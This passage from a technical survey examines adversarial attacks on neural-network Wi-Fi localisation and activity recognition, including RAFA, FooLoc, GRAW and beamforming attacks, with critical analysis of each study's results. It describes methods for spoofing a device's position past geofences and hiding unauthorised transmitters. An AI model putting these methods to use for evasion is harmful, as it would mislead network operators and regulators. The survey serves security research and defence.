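where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a signal from straight ahead gives no difference, and one from 30 degrees gives a quarter-turn. The distance comes from the phase slope across the subcarriers, because a longer path causes a steeper slope. A Fourier transform checks every combination of angle and distance, and the access point's known position turns each combination into a point on the floor.

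In an empty field, each heatmap would have one bright spot. Indoors, reflections add more, and if a cabinet blocks the direct path, the brightest spot may come from a reflection. The neural network has to identify the misleading spots using all four heatmaps.

The network treats the heatmaps as layers of a single picture, much as an image network would. An encoder condenses the stack into a more abstract representation, and a decoder expands that into one heatmap of likely positions, whose peak gives the coordinates. Liu and colleagues used a version with 12 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. The design is still in use, and *Attending to Routers Aids Indoor Wireless Localization* (2026) describes an encoder and decoder modelled on it, and adds a training penalty for errors in the angle from each access point.

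An attacker with a single antenna can only partly control the heatmaps. The phase differences between an access point's antennas depend on the direction from which the injected signal arrives, and the attacker can't change them by sending different values on different subcarriers, which affects only the apparent distance. If the attacker has a direct path to the access point, most of the injected energy therefore appears along the line towards the attacker. This energy can still brighten or dim the device's own spot where it overlaps that spot.

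### RAFA's effect on DLoc

Liu and colleagues trained DLoc on one of its public datasets and got a median error of 1.04 metres, in line with the original results. They computed RAFA's perturbations from 128 of the 8,008 training recordings and tested them on about 500 others, with random phases and delays. The attacker had one antenna and knew the network's weights.

When capped at 50 per cent of the average channel amplitude, the attack raised the median error by 0.71 metres, to about 1.75 metres. It added more than a metre in 30 per cent of cases. Ignoring synchronisation would reduce the 0.71 metres of added error by 73.4 per cent, to about 19 centimetres.

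The paper's introduction reports that Gaussian noise added 2 centimetres of error, but its results section reports 8 centimetres. The results section gives 2 centimetres for an ordinary universal perturbation, so the introduction may have mixed up the two. Even by the larger figure, RAFA was about nine times as effective as Gaussian noise. As in the test on FIRE, the noise probably had less power than RAFA's perturbation under the same cap. The ordinary universal perturbation, which had almost no effect, is probably a fairer comparison because optimisation tends to push many of its values up to the cap.

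This test was trace-driven, and the attack was strong. The perturbation's average power at the access points was 51.8 per cent of the user's (−2.9 decibels). With caps of 30 and 40 per cent, it was 20.2 and 34.6 per cent respectively. The added error was also smaller at lower caps, but the paper reports it in metres only for the strongest setting.

At that setting, the attack might be noticed. RAFA repeats its perturbation continuously, so the perturbation also overlaps the data that follows the pilot. An interfering signal only 2.9 decibels weaker than the user's leaves little margin even for Wi-Fi's slowest modes. Many packets would probably fail, and the loss would look like jamming. The recordings were made without an attacker, so they can't be used to check this.

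An average over four access points may also hide large differences between them. In free space, an access point 2 metres from the attacker receives 25 times as much of the attacker's power as one 10 metres away. In a real room, the attack could therefore heavily distort one heatmap and barely change another. The simulation drew the attacker's channels from the original recordings, so they have realistic multipath, but it didn't test where an attacker would have to stand.

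RAFA's black-box test covered only FIRE, the channel predictor, and nobody transmitted a signal at DLoc. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. For example, the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that RAFA raised localisation errors in both white-box and black-box settings by injecting perturbations into the wireless channel.

### FooLoc: a device that falsifies its own position

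*Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents FooLoc, an attack that makes a network estimate the wrong location for the attacker's own device. It works against fingerprint localisation with a single access point. An attacker might use it to get past a geofence, a rule that only devices inside a certain area may connect, or to pose as many clients in different places and take a larger share of the bandwidth.

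An outsider's signal travels through its own channel and adds an error to the estimate. FooLoc instead changes the pilot that the access point is expecting. On subcarrier $k$, the device sends $\gamma_k X_k$ instead of $X_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is a real number close to 1. The signal passes through the device's channel to antenna $m$, and the access point divides by the pilot it believes the device sent:

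$$\hat H_{m,k} = \frac{H_{m,k}\,\gamma_k X_k}{X_k} = \gamma_k H_{m,k}.$$

The perturbation therefore multiplies the channel. If the true amplitudes at two antennas are 1.0 and 0.5 and $\gamma_k = 1.1$, the access point measures 1.1 and 0.55. The factor is the same at every antenna, so the attacker chooses one number per subcarrier regardless of how many antennas the access point has.

An outsider's signal can add a perturbation to the channel over the air, as RAFA's transmissions against FIRE showed. Xiao and colleagues argue that such perturbations are infeasible, but this is true only of a device that alters its own pilot.

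The multiplication removes most of RAFA's difficulties. The perturbation has no separate clock, delay or channel, so there is nothing to synchronise or compensate for. The device applies the same factors to its data, so the access point's correction cancels them when it divides $H_{m,k}\gamma_k u_k$ by $\gamma_k H_{m,k}$ to recover the data symbol $u_k$. Communication is almost unaffected, although a subcarrier scaled by 0.85 loses 1.4 decibels against the receiver's noise.

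The attacker still needs to know roughly what the access point will measure. FooLoc estimates this from the access point's own beacons, relying on reciprocity as RAFA does. It then looks for a single set of factors that works for all the measurements taken at the attacker's current spot. For a targeted attack, which aims for a chosen false position $q$, it solves

$$\min_\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max\big(0,\;\|f(\gamma \odot X)-q\|-d_{\max}\big)\Big] + \beta\,\|\Delta\gamma\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\gamma_k-1|<0.15 .$$

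Here $X$ is a set of channel amplitudes, $f$ is the localisation network, and $\gamma\odot X$ multiplies each amplitude by the factor for its subcarrier. The first term is zero when the estimate is within $d_{\max}$ of the target, so the computation focuses on measurements whose estimates are still farther away. The term with $\beta$ penalises jumps between neighbouring subcarriers, which would make the channel look less natural. An untargeted attack, which accepts any false position, instead pushes the estimate at least $d_{\min}$ away from the true position.

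These two distances also determine whether an attack succeeds on a measurement. A targeted attack succeeds if the estimate falls within $d_{\max}$ of the chosen spot, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the error is at least $d_{\min}$. Xiao and colleagues set $d_{\min}$ to the 90th-percentile error on clean measurements plus half the spacing between training positions, so that the network's ordinary errors do not count as successes. Without an attack, at most 0.1 per cent of estimates in the trace-driven test met either condition.

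### FooLoc's results

For the trace-driven test, Xiao and colleagues recorded CSI at 2.4 gigahertz in a 12-by-18-metre meeting room. The access point had two antennas, and the training positions were 1.5 metres apart. They attacked two neural networks with different architectures from 40 other positions.

| Measure | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, no attack (m) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
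| Median error, untargeted attack (m) | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Success, untargeted attack (%) | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Median distance from chosen spot, no attack (m) | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Median distance from chosen spot, targeted attack (m) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Success within 0.75 m of chosen spot (%) | 74.1 | 71.8 |

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), a power ratio measured at the access point, was about −19 decibels, which corresponds to a typical amplitude change of about 11 per cent. If every factor had reached the 15 per cent limit, the PSR would have been −16.5 decibels.

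The targeted attack had to move the location estimates only about 1.6 metres, because the researchers chose the nearest spots beyond the network's usual range of error as targets. The test therefore doesn't show whether a device could make itself appear at the far end of a building.

The over-the-air test used research radios at 5 gigahertz in a corridor, with people walking up and down nearby stairs. Xiao and colleagues trained the networks at ten positions 60 centimetres apart and attacked from ten others, aiming for spots 1.8 metres away. A targeted attack now succeeded if the estimated position was within 30 centimetres of the target. This happened for 65.7 per cent of measurements on one network and 77.5 per cent on the other, while untargeted attacks succeeded for more than 99 per cent. The PSR was about −18 decibels. The paper gives no errors in metres for this test, so only the success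 thresholds indicate how far the attacks shifted the estimates.

These experiments are strong evidence that a device can mislead a neural network when it has the network's weights and transmits from a fixed, known position. The access point's training data also came from transmissions by the same board later used for the attack, so the experiments left out the hardware differences that a phone absent from the training data would introduce.

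In a trace-driven test, Xiao and colleagues found that the attack was weaker when they computed perturbations on one network and used them against the other, so knowledge of the weights mattered. They also tested random factors of up to 45 per cent above or below 1, three times FooLoc's limit. The transferred perturbations did more damage than the random factors on one network and about the same on the other. Random factors in that range add a perturbation with about 6.8 per cent of the signal's power, compared with a maximum of 2.25 per cent for FooLoc, so the optimised attack still needed less power. But an attacker who didn't mind being conspicuous could do considerable harm with random factors alone.

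### Altering the signal to protect privacy

The same technique can also protect a user. *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues, 2022) examines off-device positioning, in which a network, or anyone with a suitable receiver, can locate a phone from its transmissions without the owner's consent. The "attacker" in this paper is a user who wants to communicate without revealing an exact position.

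The phone sends its signal together with a few delayed copies, each with its own strength and phase. For example, it could send the signal at 0.8 of its normal amplitude and a copy at 0.6 one sample later. The total power stays the same because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. The copy looks like another echo to the receiver. On an 80-megahertz Wi-Fi channel, a delay of one sample corresponds to a path 3.75 metres longer.

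On each subcarrier, the copies multiply the channel by one complex number, so the effect has the same form as FooLoc's, with changes in phase as well as amplitude. Each OFDM symbol begins with a guard interval that absorbs echoes, so the receiver can decode the data normally as long as the real and artificial echoes together fit within that interval.

Huang and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the copies. The white-box version uses the positioning network's weights and the current channel. The transfer version uses another positioning network, the pool version picks from sequences computed in advance for other places, and the random version needs no knowledge at all. *Sec5GLoc* (2025) describes the method as essentially an over-the-air adversarial example, but Huang and colleagues ran trace-driven tests, applying it to recorded measurements.

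The outdoor recordings were made in a suburban area with a 64-antenna base station on a tall building. Without a perturbation, the mean error was about 23 metres and the median about 4 metres. A random sequence of eight samples raised the mean to 68 metres and the median to 24 metres. Longer sequences and better knowledge of the system increased the errors further.

The indoor recordings covered a 4.2-by-2.9-metre part of a lab, with one four-antenna access point in direct view. The mean error was about 8 centimetres and the median was 4. Random sequences raised the mean to 63 centimetres and the median to 54. The white-box version added only another 5 to 6 centimetres. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, errors of more than 50 centimetres reduced the achievable data rate by 8 per cent, from 3.27 to about 3 bits per subcarrier.

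Random sequences work well as attacks partly because they change the signal a lot. With eight random copies of similar average strength, only about an eighth of the energy arrives at each of the eight delays. The network never saw such channels in training, so much of the error probably comes from unfamiliar input, and the attacker has little need to choose the direction of the change carefully. FooLoc makes much smaller changes and benefits more from knowing the model.

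### Why a small map limits the error

The positioning network in this study doesn't output coordinates directly. It gives a probability $m_k$ to each point $g_k$ on a grid, and the estimated position is the average

$$\hat x = \sum_k m_k\, g_k, \qquad m_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k m_k = 1 .$$

Suppose the grid has three points, at 0, 1 and 2 metres, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate is the probability-weighted average, 0.4 metres. However an attacker changes the probabilities, the average stays between 0 and 2 metres. Likewise, an estimate on a floor plan can't fall outside the area the grid covers.

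The indoor grid measured 5.1 metres diagonally, so no attack could cause a larger error than that. For a phone in the middle, the limit is half as much. On the much larger outdoor map, Huang and colleagues put the largest possible error at about 600 metres. An error of 60 centimetres in the lab and one of 60 metres in a suburb may therefore reflect similar damage to the model.

They also use the bounded map to explain why the indoor error stopped growing once the sequences reached eight samples, but this can only be part of the explanation. If the true positions were spread evenly over the area, always guessing the centre would give a mean error of about 1.37 metres. The error under the strongest attack was about half that, so the network still had useful information about the phone's position.

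The surviving information probably includes direction. The artificial echoes multiply the channel to every antenna by the same number, which leaves the phase differences between antennas unchanged. Huang and colleagues' outdoor results fit this explanation. The white-box attack did much more damage to a network whose input contained only the strengths of the echoes at each antenna, without those phase differences, than to one whose input preserved them. Indoors, the comparison was reversed after the networks had undergone adversarial training, so the choice of input doesn't determine robustness on its own.

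A connection also still reveals the phone's rough location, because the phone has to be within range of the receiver. Huang and colleagues expect systems that combine several access points to be harder to mislead, since each access point would measure the same artificial echoes through a different channel.

### Attacks on signal strength

Many indoor systems read only the received signal strength from each nearby access point, which almost any phone can report. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization* (2021) applied three white-box gradient attacks to such networks and found them highly vulnerable when predicting either floor or position. The attacks were digital and could change each reading separately. To do the same by radio, an attacker would have to influence the signal from each access point individually.

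*Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* (2025) considers attackers who control access points and make their readings constant or random, or shift them by a fixed or random amount. A fixed shift is the easiest to produce, because reducing an access point's transmit power by 20 decibels makes it appear 20 decibels weaker everywhere. In free space, a receiver would see the same drop if it moved from 3 metres away to 30. The attacker needs no gradient or knowledge of the model. The paper's localiser is a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, so the threat is not specific to deep learning.

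### Hiding an unauthorised transmitter

Regulators and network operators also use localisation to find people who transmit without permission. Sensors spread over an area report signal strength, and a neural network estimates the transmitter's position. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid (2025), in *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization*, simulated a transmitter that hides its position by shaping its beam.

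If the transmitter's antenna weights are $w$, sensor $i$ receives

$$r_i = |w^H h_i|^2\, d_i^{-\alpha} + n_i ,$$

where $h_i$ describes the phases in the direction of the sensor, $d_i$ is the distance, $\alpha$ sets how quickly power falls with distance, and $n_i$ is noise. With $\alpha=2$, a sensor twice as far away normally receives a quarter of the power. If the transmitter sends four times as much power in that direction, the two readings become equal. By choosing $w$, it can make the pattern of readings resemble that of a transmitter somewhere else. It must also keep enough power pointed at its own intended receiver to maintain the link.

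With 16 antenna elements and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels at the intended receiver, the localisation error rose to as much as five times its normal value. With 128 elements it rose more than tenfold. More sensors helped the defender, but even with one in every cell of a one-metre grid, an eight-element array could triple the error. Stricter demands on the link left less freedom to mislead the sensors. In some runs, the false position then lay in the direction of the intended receiver, which could reveal where the receiver was.

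The simulated area was 100 metres square and had no reflections. The attacker knew the network's weights and every sensor's position, and the results include only cases in which the optimisation converged. Real buildings would distort the beam, and an attacker who didn't know the sensors' positions couldn't shape their readings so precisely.

### Comparing the attacks

Boora, Wang and Mao (2022) tested a digital attack in *Robust Massive MIMO Localization Using Neural ODE in Adversarial Environments*. They converted simulated CSI into an image of angles and delays, then used the fast gradient sign method to change the image's values slightly. In their example, the localisation error grew from 7 centimetres to 3.97 metres.

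| Study | Attacker's position | Attacker's knowledge | Type of test | Size of the attack | Error without and with attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DLoc | Separate transmitter | Weights and own channels, not the input | Trace-driven | −2.9 dB average power at the receivers | 1.04 → about 1.75, median |
| Xiao and colleagues, meeting room | The located device | Weights, own position and similar CSI | Trace-driven | About −19 dB power at the receiver | 0.60 → 3.30 and 0.54 → 3.45, median |
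| Xiao and colleagues, corridor | The located device | Weights, own position and similar CSI | Over the air | About −18 dB power at the receiver | Not given |
| Huang and colleagues, outdoors | The located device | None (random version) | Trace-driven | Eight random copies, total power unchanged | 23 → 68, mean |
| Huang and colleagues, indoors | The located device | None (random version) | Trace-driven | Random copies, total power unchanged | 0.08 → 0.63, mean |
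| Boora and colleagues | Not modelled | Weights and exact input | Digital | 0.01 per image value | 0.07 → 3.97, one example |
| Ezemaduka and Abouzeid | The located transmitter | Weights and sensor positions | Simulated | Beam shape, within a power limit | Up to 5 times higher with 16 elements |

Errors in metres are comparable only relative to the size of the area. Even so, the attacker's position seems to matter a great deal. FooLoc multiplied the median error by five or six with about a fortieth of RAFA's relative power. The two attacks had different targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the mechanism. A device that alters its own pilot has to mislead one access point and has no synchronisation problem, while an outsider has to mislead four access points through four channels.

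For the same reason, FooLoc's over-the-air success does little to show whether an outsider could mislead somebody else's robot. The evidence on that threat to localisation comes mainly from RAFA's trace-driven test.

### Would classical localisation fail too?

None of these studies directly compares a classical localiser with a neural one under the same manipulated signal. Huang and colleagues state that attacks on methods based on angles or travel times are generally ineffective against neural networks, but they don't test this. Even if true, it wouldn't show how classical methods respond to attacks designed for networks. DLoc would suit such a comparison, because a simple rule could pick a position from the same four heatmaps without the network.

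An outsider's signal can disturb a classical measurement of angle. For example, if an access point has two antennas half a wavelength apart and a device is straight ahead, both antennas should measure the same phase. An injected signal with 20 per cent of the amplitude of the device's signal can shift the phase at each antenna by up to 11.5 degrees. If it shifts them by that much in opposite directions, the access point measures a difference of 23 degrees and calculates an angle of 7.4 degrees, which misplaces a device 5 metres away by 65 centimetres. At the average power of RAFA's attack on DLoc, the same calculation gives an error of 31 degrees, or 3 metres.

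These are worst cases for a single pair of antennas on one subcarrier, and a real system would average over many. They are still large enough that RAFA's 71 centimetres can't be attributed to the neural network without a test. A classical method might discount a weak injected signal as one more reflection, then switch its estimate to the attacker's direction once that signal became the strongest.

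When the located device alters its own pilot, classical methods based on angles should do better. FooLoc's factors and Huang and colleagues' artificial echoes are the same at every antenna, so they cancel in the ratio between two antennas. An angle calculated from that ratio on each subcarrier wouldn't change, except for noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that a device with several antennas might fool such methods by steering its signal. Absolute travel times are less secure, since an extra delay of 50 nanoseconds adds 15 metres to the apparent distance. Differences in arrival time between access points would stay the same.

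In Xiao and colleagues' plots, the measurement after a targeted attack still looked much like the original and very unlike those from the spot the attacker chose, yet the network placed the device within 75 centimetres of that spot 99.6 per cent of the time. A classical fingerprint system that looks for the most similar recorded measurement would probably have placed the device near its true position, so in that example the learned model itself seems to be the weak point.

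Signal-strength methods have no such advantage. A transmitter that changes its power or beam shape changes the signal strength that both classical and learned methods depend on. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid cite earlier work that used transmission patterns to falsify a transmitter's position without targeting deep learning.

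## Recognising people and movements from Wi-Fi

A localisation network can estimate a position from a single channel measurement, but a model that recognises movement needs a sequence, because sitting down and standing up pass through the same postures and produce similar channels at those moments. The sequence gives an attacker many more values to alter, but the attacker has to alter each packet before the rest of the movement has happened.

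### From movement to label

On one subcarrier between two fixed radios, let $s$ be the combined amplitude of all the static paths, $r$ the amplitude of the reflection from the person, and $d(t)$ the length of the reflected path at time $t$. The power of the channel is then

$$|H(t)|^2 = s^2 + r^2 + 2sr\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi d(t)}{\lambda}+\theta\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\theta$ a fixed phase. The power rises and falls once each time the reflected path changes by a wavelength. If somebody walks at 0.6 metres per second straight towards two radios standing side by side, the path shortens by 1.2 metres per second. At 5 gigahertz, that produces 20 ripples per second. A fall would typically cause a short burst of fast ripples followed by very little.

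The classifier takes a window of consecutive measurements as input. In UT-HAR, one of the public datasets that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used, each sample covers three antennas, 30 subcarriers and 250 packets, or 22,500 amplitudes. Some classifiers use these amplitudes directly, and others first convert them into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each ripple frequency over time. A common model is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the measurements in order and keeps a running summary of them. A bidirectional LSTM also processes them in reverse order. The classifier gives each activity a probability and outputs the most likely one.

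### What time adds to the attack

An attacker manipulating Wi-Fi signals over the air doesn't know how the movement will continue, and usually doesn't know which time window the classifier will use. An attacker targeting an image classifier can compute the perturbation from the complete image.

Window length and sampling rate vary a lot between classifiers. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) attacked several classifiers in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*. One reads two-second windows at 500 measurements per second, another reads two-second windows at 100, and a third accepts windows of any length.

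Suppose an attacker designs a perturbation for a two-second window and puts nearly all its strength into the middle half-second. If the classifier's window starts 1.25 seconds later than the attacker assumed, it contains none of that half-second. The sampling rate can also distort the perturbation. One that raises one packet and lowers the next becomes a constant increase if the classifier keeps only every second packet.

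### From altered data to transmitted signals

Early attacks avoided the timing problem by changing the recorded data. WiCAM, which Xu, Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, uses a surrogate model with an attention mechanism to find the most important subcarriers and moments, then applies a gradient perturbation only there. This digital attack assumes access to the complete input. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues say the attacker must also know the target model, while Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe WiCAM as a black-box attack because it relies on a surrogate.

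ZigBee, Bluetooth and some cellular transmitters share the 2.4-gigahertz band with Wi-Fi and can unintentionally disrupt activity recognition. *IS-WARS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this interference into a deliberate attack using transmitted signals. If such an attack resembled ordinary interference, a user might blame the errors on a crowded band.

In *WiAdv*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked gesture recognition. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe the result as gesture spoofing with full-duplex radios, which receive and transmit at the same time. Such a radio can pick up a signal and send back an altered copy, which reaches the receiver like another reflection. The system may then report a gesture that nobody made.

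In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) altered the packet preamble and report that this influenced the sensing model without disrupting normal communication. They call their attack the first physical attack on Wi-Fi sensing with deep learning, although *IS-WARS* and WiAdv came earlier.

Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues argue that all three transmitted attacks depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as a known model or perfect synchronisation with the classifier's window. The table shows how they classify the assumptions, including those of their own system, GRAW. It omits WiAdv because they do not classify its assumptions.

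| Attack | Where the change enters | Target model | Window length, duration and sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCAM | The model's input | Known | Known |
| IS-WARS | The transmitted signal | Known | Known |
| Li and colleagues | The preamble | Unknown | Known |
| GRAW | The preamble | Unknown | Unknown |

Their comparison also leaves out WiIntruder, the attack by Cao and colleagues described earlier, which uses universal perturbations designed to tolerate synchronisation errors. Cao and colleagues tested it against user authentication, respiratory monitoring and more ordinary sensing tasks. The claim that GRAW outperforms other transmitted attacks therefore applies only to those in the comparison.

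### How GRAW works

GRAW runs in the Wi-Fi router and targets a user's device that recognises activities without permission. The "attacker" is the person protecting their privacy, as in the previous section's work on off-device positioning. The router changes its preamble, sending $x+b$ on a subcarrier where the device expects $x$. The device then estimates the channel as $h(1+b/x)$ instead of its true value $h$, so the change is multiplicative, as in FooLoc.

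The system first needs examples of effective perturbations. To produce them, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues train a surrogate model, a bidirectional LSTM, on labelled CSI recorded earlier. They then use complete recordings to compute the gradient perturbations that most increase the surrogate's error. These perturbations can't be used in a live attack because computing them requires the whole movement, including the part that hasn't happened yet.

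A small network therefore learns to produce similar perturbations from past measurements alone. It takes the five most recent channel measurements, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 measurements per second, and outputs the next perturbation. The researchers train it with generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards the network for behaving like the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward it whenever the target made a mistake, but the router has no access to the target's output.

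This method trains two networks against each other. The generator $\pi$ turns recent channel measurements $c_i$ into a perturbation $a_i$. The discriminator $D$ tries to tell these pairs from pairs that contain a reference perturbation $\hat a_i$:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\log D(c_i,a_i)\big] + \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[\log\big(1-D(c_i,\hat a_i)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathcal E(\pi).$$

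The discriminator learns to output values near 1 for the generator's pairs and near 0 for the reference pairs. The generator learns to lower the discriminator's output for its own pairs, making them harder to distinguish from the reference pairs. The last term, in which $\mathcal E$ measures randomness, encourages the generator to explore different perturbations. A simpler method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to copy each reference perturbation separately, and often does worse in environments that are not in its training data.

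The generator's output also has to fit through a single preamble. It proposes a separate change for each receiving antenna, but one transmitted value $b$ affects all of them. GRAW chooses the value whose effect comes closest to the proposal. If $\mathbf h$ contains the channel amplitudes at the receiving antennas and $\mathbf a$ the proposed changes, the best value is

$$b = x\,\frac{\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf a}{\|\mathbf h\|^2}.$$

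For example, with $\mathbf h=(1,\,0.5)$ and $\mathbf a=(0.2,\,-0.2)$, the formula gives $b/x = 0.08$. The estimates then rise by 0.08 and 0.04, although the generator's perturbation $\mathbf a$ would have lowered the second. In tests on recordings, halving a classifier's accuracy under this restriction took less than 1.9 decibels more perturbation than it would with a hypothetical router that could send each antenna its own preamble.

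Finally, GRAW scales the perturbation using the average strength of the perturbations it has already sent. The router measures the channel from packets that the device sends, relying on reciprocity. Movement at 1.5 metres per second makes a measurement outdated after about 20 milliseconds, so the router and device must exchange packets at least that often.

The researchers call this "zero-knowledge" operation, but the term is accurate only for knowledge about the target. GRAW still needs labelled recordings of the activities it should hide. In the proposed use, residents also switch it on when they want privacy, which indicates when an activity is taking place.

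### GRAW's results

Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues tested GRAW against seven classifiers. One had the same design as the surrogate. The others were an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network combined with an LSTM, a random forest, and a convolutional network and a transformer that both take spectrograms as input.

The data came from five environments. One public dataset covers six people in one environment over eight days. Another covers 30 people in three environments, one of which had no line of sight between the radios. The researchers added 1,440 samples from six volunteers. Most tests were trace-driven, using these recordings.

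They measure success as the relative loss of accuracy, $(A_0-A)/A_0$, where $A_0$ is the accuracy without an attack and $A$ the accuracy under attack. At a success rate of 50 per cent, an accuracy of 90 per cent therefore falls to 45 per cent. Their perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the average ratio of the perturbation's amplitude to the preamble's at the transmitter. With the usual decibel conversion for amplitudes, a PSR of −4 decibels means the perturbation has 63 per cent of the preamble's amplitude.

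Of the transmitted attacks compared, only GRAW reduced every classifier to the accuracy of random guessing. At the same PSR, its success rate was up to 76.7 per cent higher than that of the other methods. It performed almost as well as digital attacks, including WiCAM. On the classifier that matched the surrogate, it needed at most 1.9 decibels more perturbation than they did to reach success rates of 50 and 80 per cent.

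Timing explains part of this. Attacks that use the whole recording concentrate their power on the most sensitive moments, which a classifier reading a different stretch can miss. GRAW can't predict which moments will matter, so it spreads its power fairly evenly, and any window contains a similar share.

Imitation learning helped most when the surroundings changed. In one test, the system learned from recordings made without a line of sight, then attacked a classifier in an environment with one. GRAW reached a 75 per cent success rate at −3 decibels, while behavioural cloning needed +3 decibels, twice the amplitude, to do the same.

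The comparison does not include random perturbations of the same strength as GRAW's. Yang, Zou and Xie (2022) found in *RobustSense* that Gaussian noise alone could sharply reduce the accuracy of activity recognition. Random factors at 63 per cent of the preamble's amplitude might also reduce accuracy a lot, so it is unclear how much of GRAW's effect comes from its choice of perturbation.

The effect also varied widely between activities, which the average doesn't show. At −3 decibels, one classifier recognised almost no falls, while its accuracy on running decreased far less. In the researchers' own dataset, most perturbed samples were classified as "turn". The perturbations seem to push inputs towards one dominant label, so activities already near that label are misclassified less often.

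### Lost packets and closed chips

The over-the-air test used two software-defined radios with two antennas each. The generator took 0.6 milliseconds to produce each perturbation, well within the 20 milliseconds between measurements. At a PSR of −4 decibels, GRAW had a success rate of more than 50 per cent, and 99.7 per cent of 1,000-byte packets still arrived intact.

These two figures describe a partial success. Halving the accuracy of a good five-activity classifier leaves it at about 45 per cent, more than twice the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The live system's accuracy fell to the guessing level when the perturbation reached −2 decibels. At −3 decibels, the share of lost packets had already grown twelvefold, from 0.3 to 3.7 per cent. Links that send the same data over both antennas coped with perturbations of up to +2 decibels, but they are somewhat slower than links that send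 separate data over each.

Packets fail because GRAW alters the preamble and leaves the data as it was. If the router sends a data symbol $u$, the device receives $hu$ and divides by its wrong estimate:

$$\hat u = \frac{hu}{h(1+b/x)} = \frac{u}{1+b/x}.$$

When $b/x=0.5$, the symbol shrinks to two-thirds of its size, which does little harm if it carries its bits only in the phase. When $b/x$ is below −1, the symbol changes sign and its bits can flip. FooLoc avoids this damage by altering the data in the same way.

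The device uses one channel estimate for the whole packet, so a bad estimate can corrupt thousands of bits at once, while an adequate one lets all the data through. At −4 decibels, the measured error rate was 3 in 10,000 bits, an average of 2.4 wrong bits per 8,000-bit packet. If the errors had been independent, only about 9 per cent of packets would have arrived without any, but 99.7 per cent did.

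Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues say that most of the data bits in the failed packets were wrong, with error counts of around 3,700 to 4,000. This can't be true of every failed packet. At −4 decibels, an average of 2.4 errors per packet works out to an average of about 800 per failed packet, and at −3 decibels the same calculation gives about 130. The errors are clearly concentrated in a few packets, but many failed packets must have had far fewer errors than the worst ones, unless the researchers counted the two rates over different packets.

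Owners of ordinary routers can't use GRAW today. Commodity chips can export channel measurements, but neither the chips nor open-source router firmware such as OpenWrt lets software change the preamble. The researchers propose that chip makers build GRAW in, and they see the restriction as useful because open access would create another security risk. The restriction limits residents more than a determined attacker, who can use a software-defined radio.

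### A benchmark of digital attacks

The studies above mostly attack different models on different data, so it is hard to tell what makes a sensing model fragile. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, still found very few studies of such vulnerabilities. The benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes applies the same set of attacks to many models. Its revised version covers five architectures and four public datasets, and also tests adversarial training and randomised smoothing as defences. All the attacks are digital, meaning they change the processed CSI just before it enters the model.

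The first version of the paper used three datasets: UT-HAR with seven activities, NTU-HAR with six, and NTU-HID with the gaits of 14 people. The table shows its average success rates for white-box attacks, measured as the percentage of samples that the model mislabels.

| Perturbation power relative to the CSI | UT-HAR (activities) | NTU-HAR (activities) | NTU-HID (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 62.3 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
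| −20 dB | 55.8 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| −40 dB | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

These averages combine several models and attacks, and the standard deviations at the two larger sizes are between 37 and 46 percentage points. A particular model could therefore resist the attacks almost completely or hardly at all.

The first version also concluded that small models were consistently less robust than large ones. This doesn't directly contradict the revised version's finding in favour of simple networks, because the simple network is far larger than the first version's small models. It is a multilayer perceptron, in which every input value connects to every unit of the first layer, and it has between 11 and 96 million parameters, while the small models had between 29,000 and 82,000.

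A perceptron gets this large because its input is large. Connecting UT-HAR's 22,500 amplitudes to 500 units takes more than 11 million weights, and NTU-HAR's 171,000 amplitudes would take 85 million. The small models also all take a compressed form of the input from a shared encoder, so they differed in more than size. The original finding therefore can't be taken as a general rule about small models, and the new one gives no assurance about a network small enough for a cheap sensor.

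The shared encoder probably also explains the transfer results. At −10 decibels, untargeted perturbations computed on one small model fooled another small model in 83.2 per cent of cases, compared with 16.2 per cent between large models and 10 to 16 per cent between small and large ones. These results fit the concern raised earlier about wireless foundation models, although the experiment changed only the final layers and kept the task the same.

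The revised version reports that activity recognition is highly susceptible to attack and that identifying people is inherently resistant. But the attacks on the activity models were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, whereas the attacks on the identification models were targeted. With 14 people, a targeted attack has to produce one particular label out of the 13 wrong ones.

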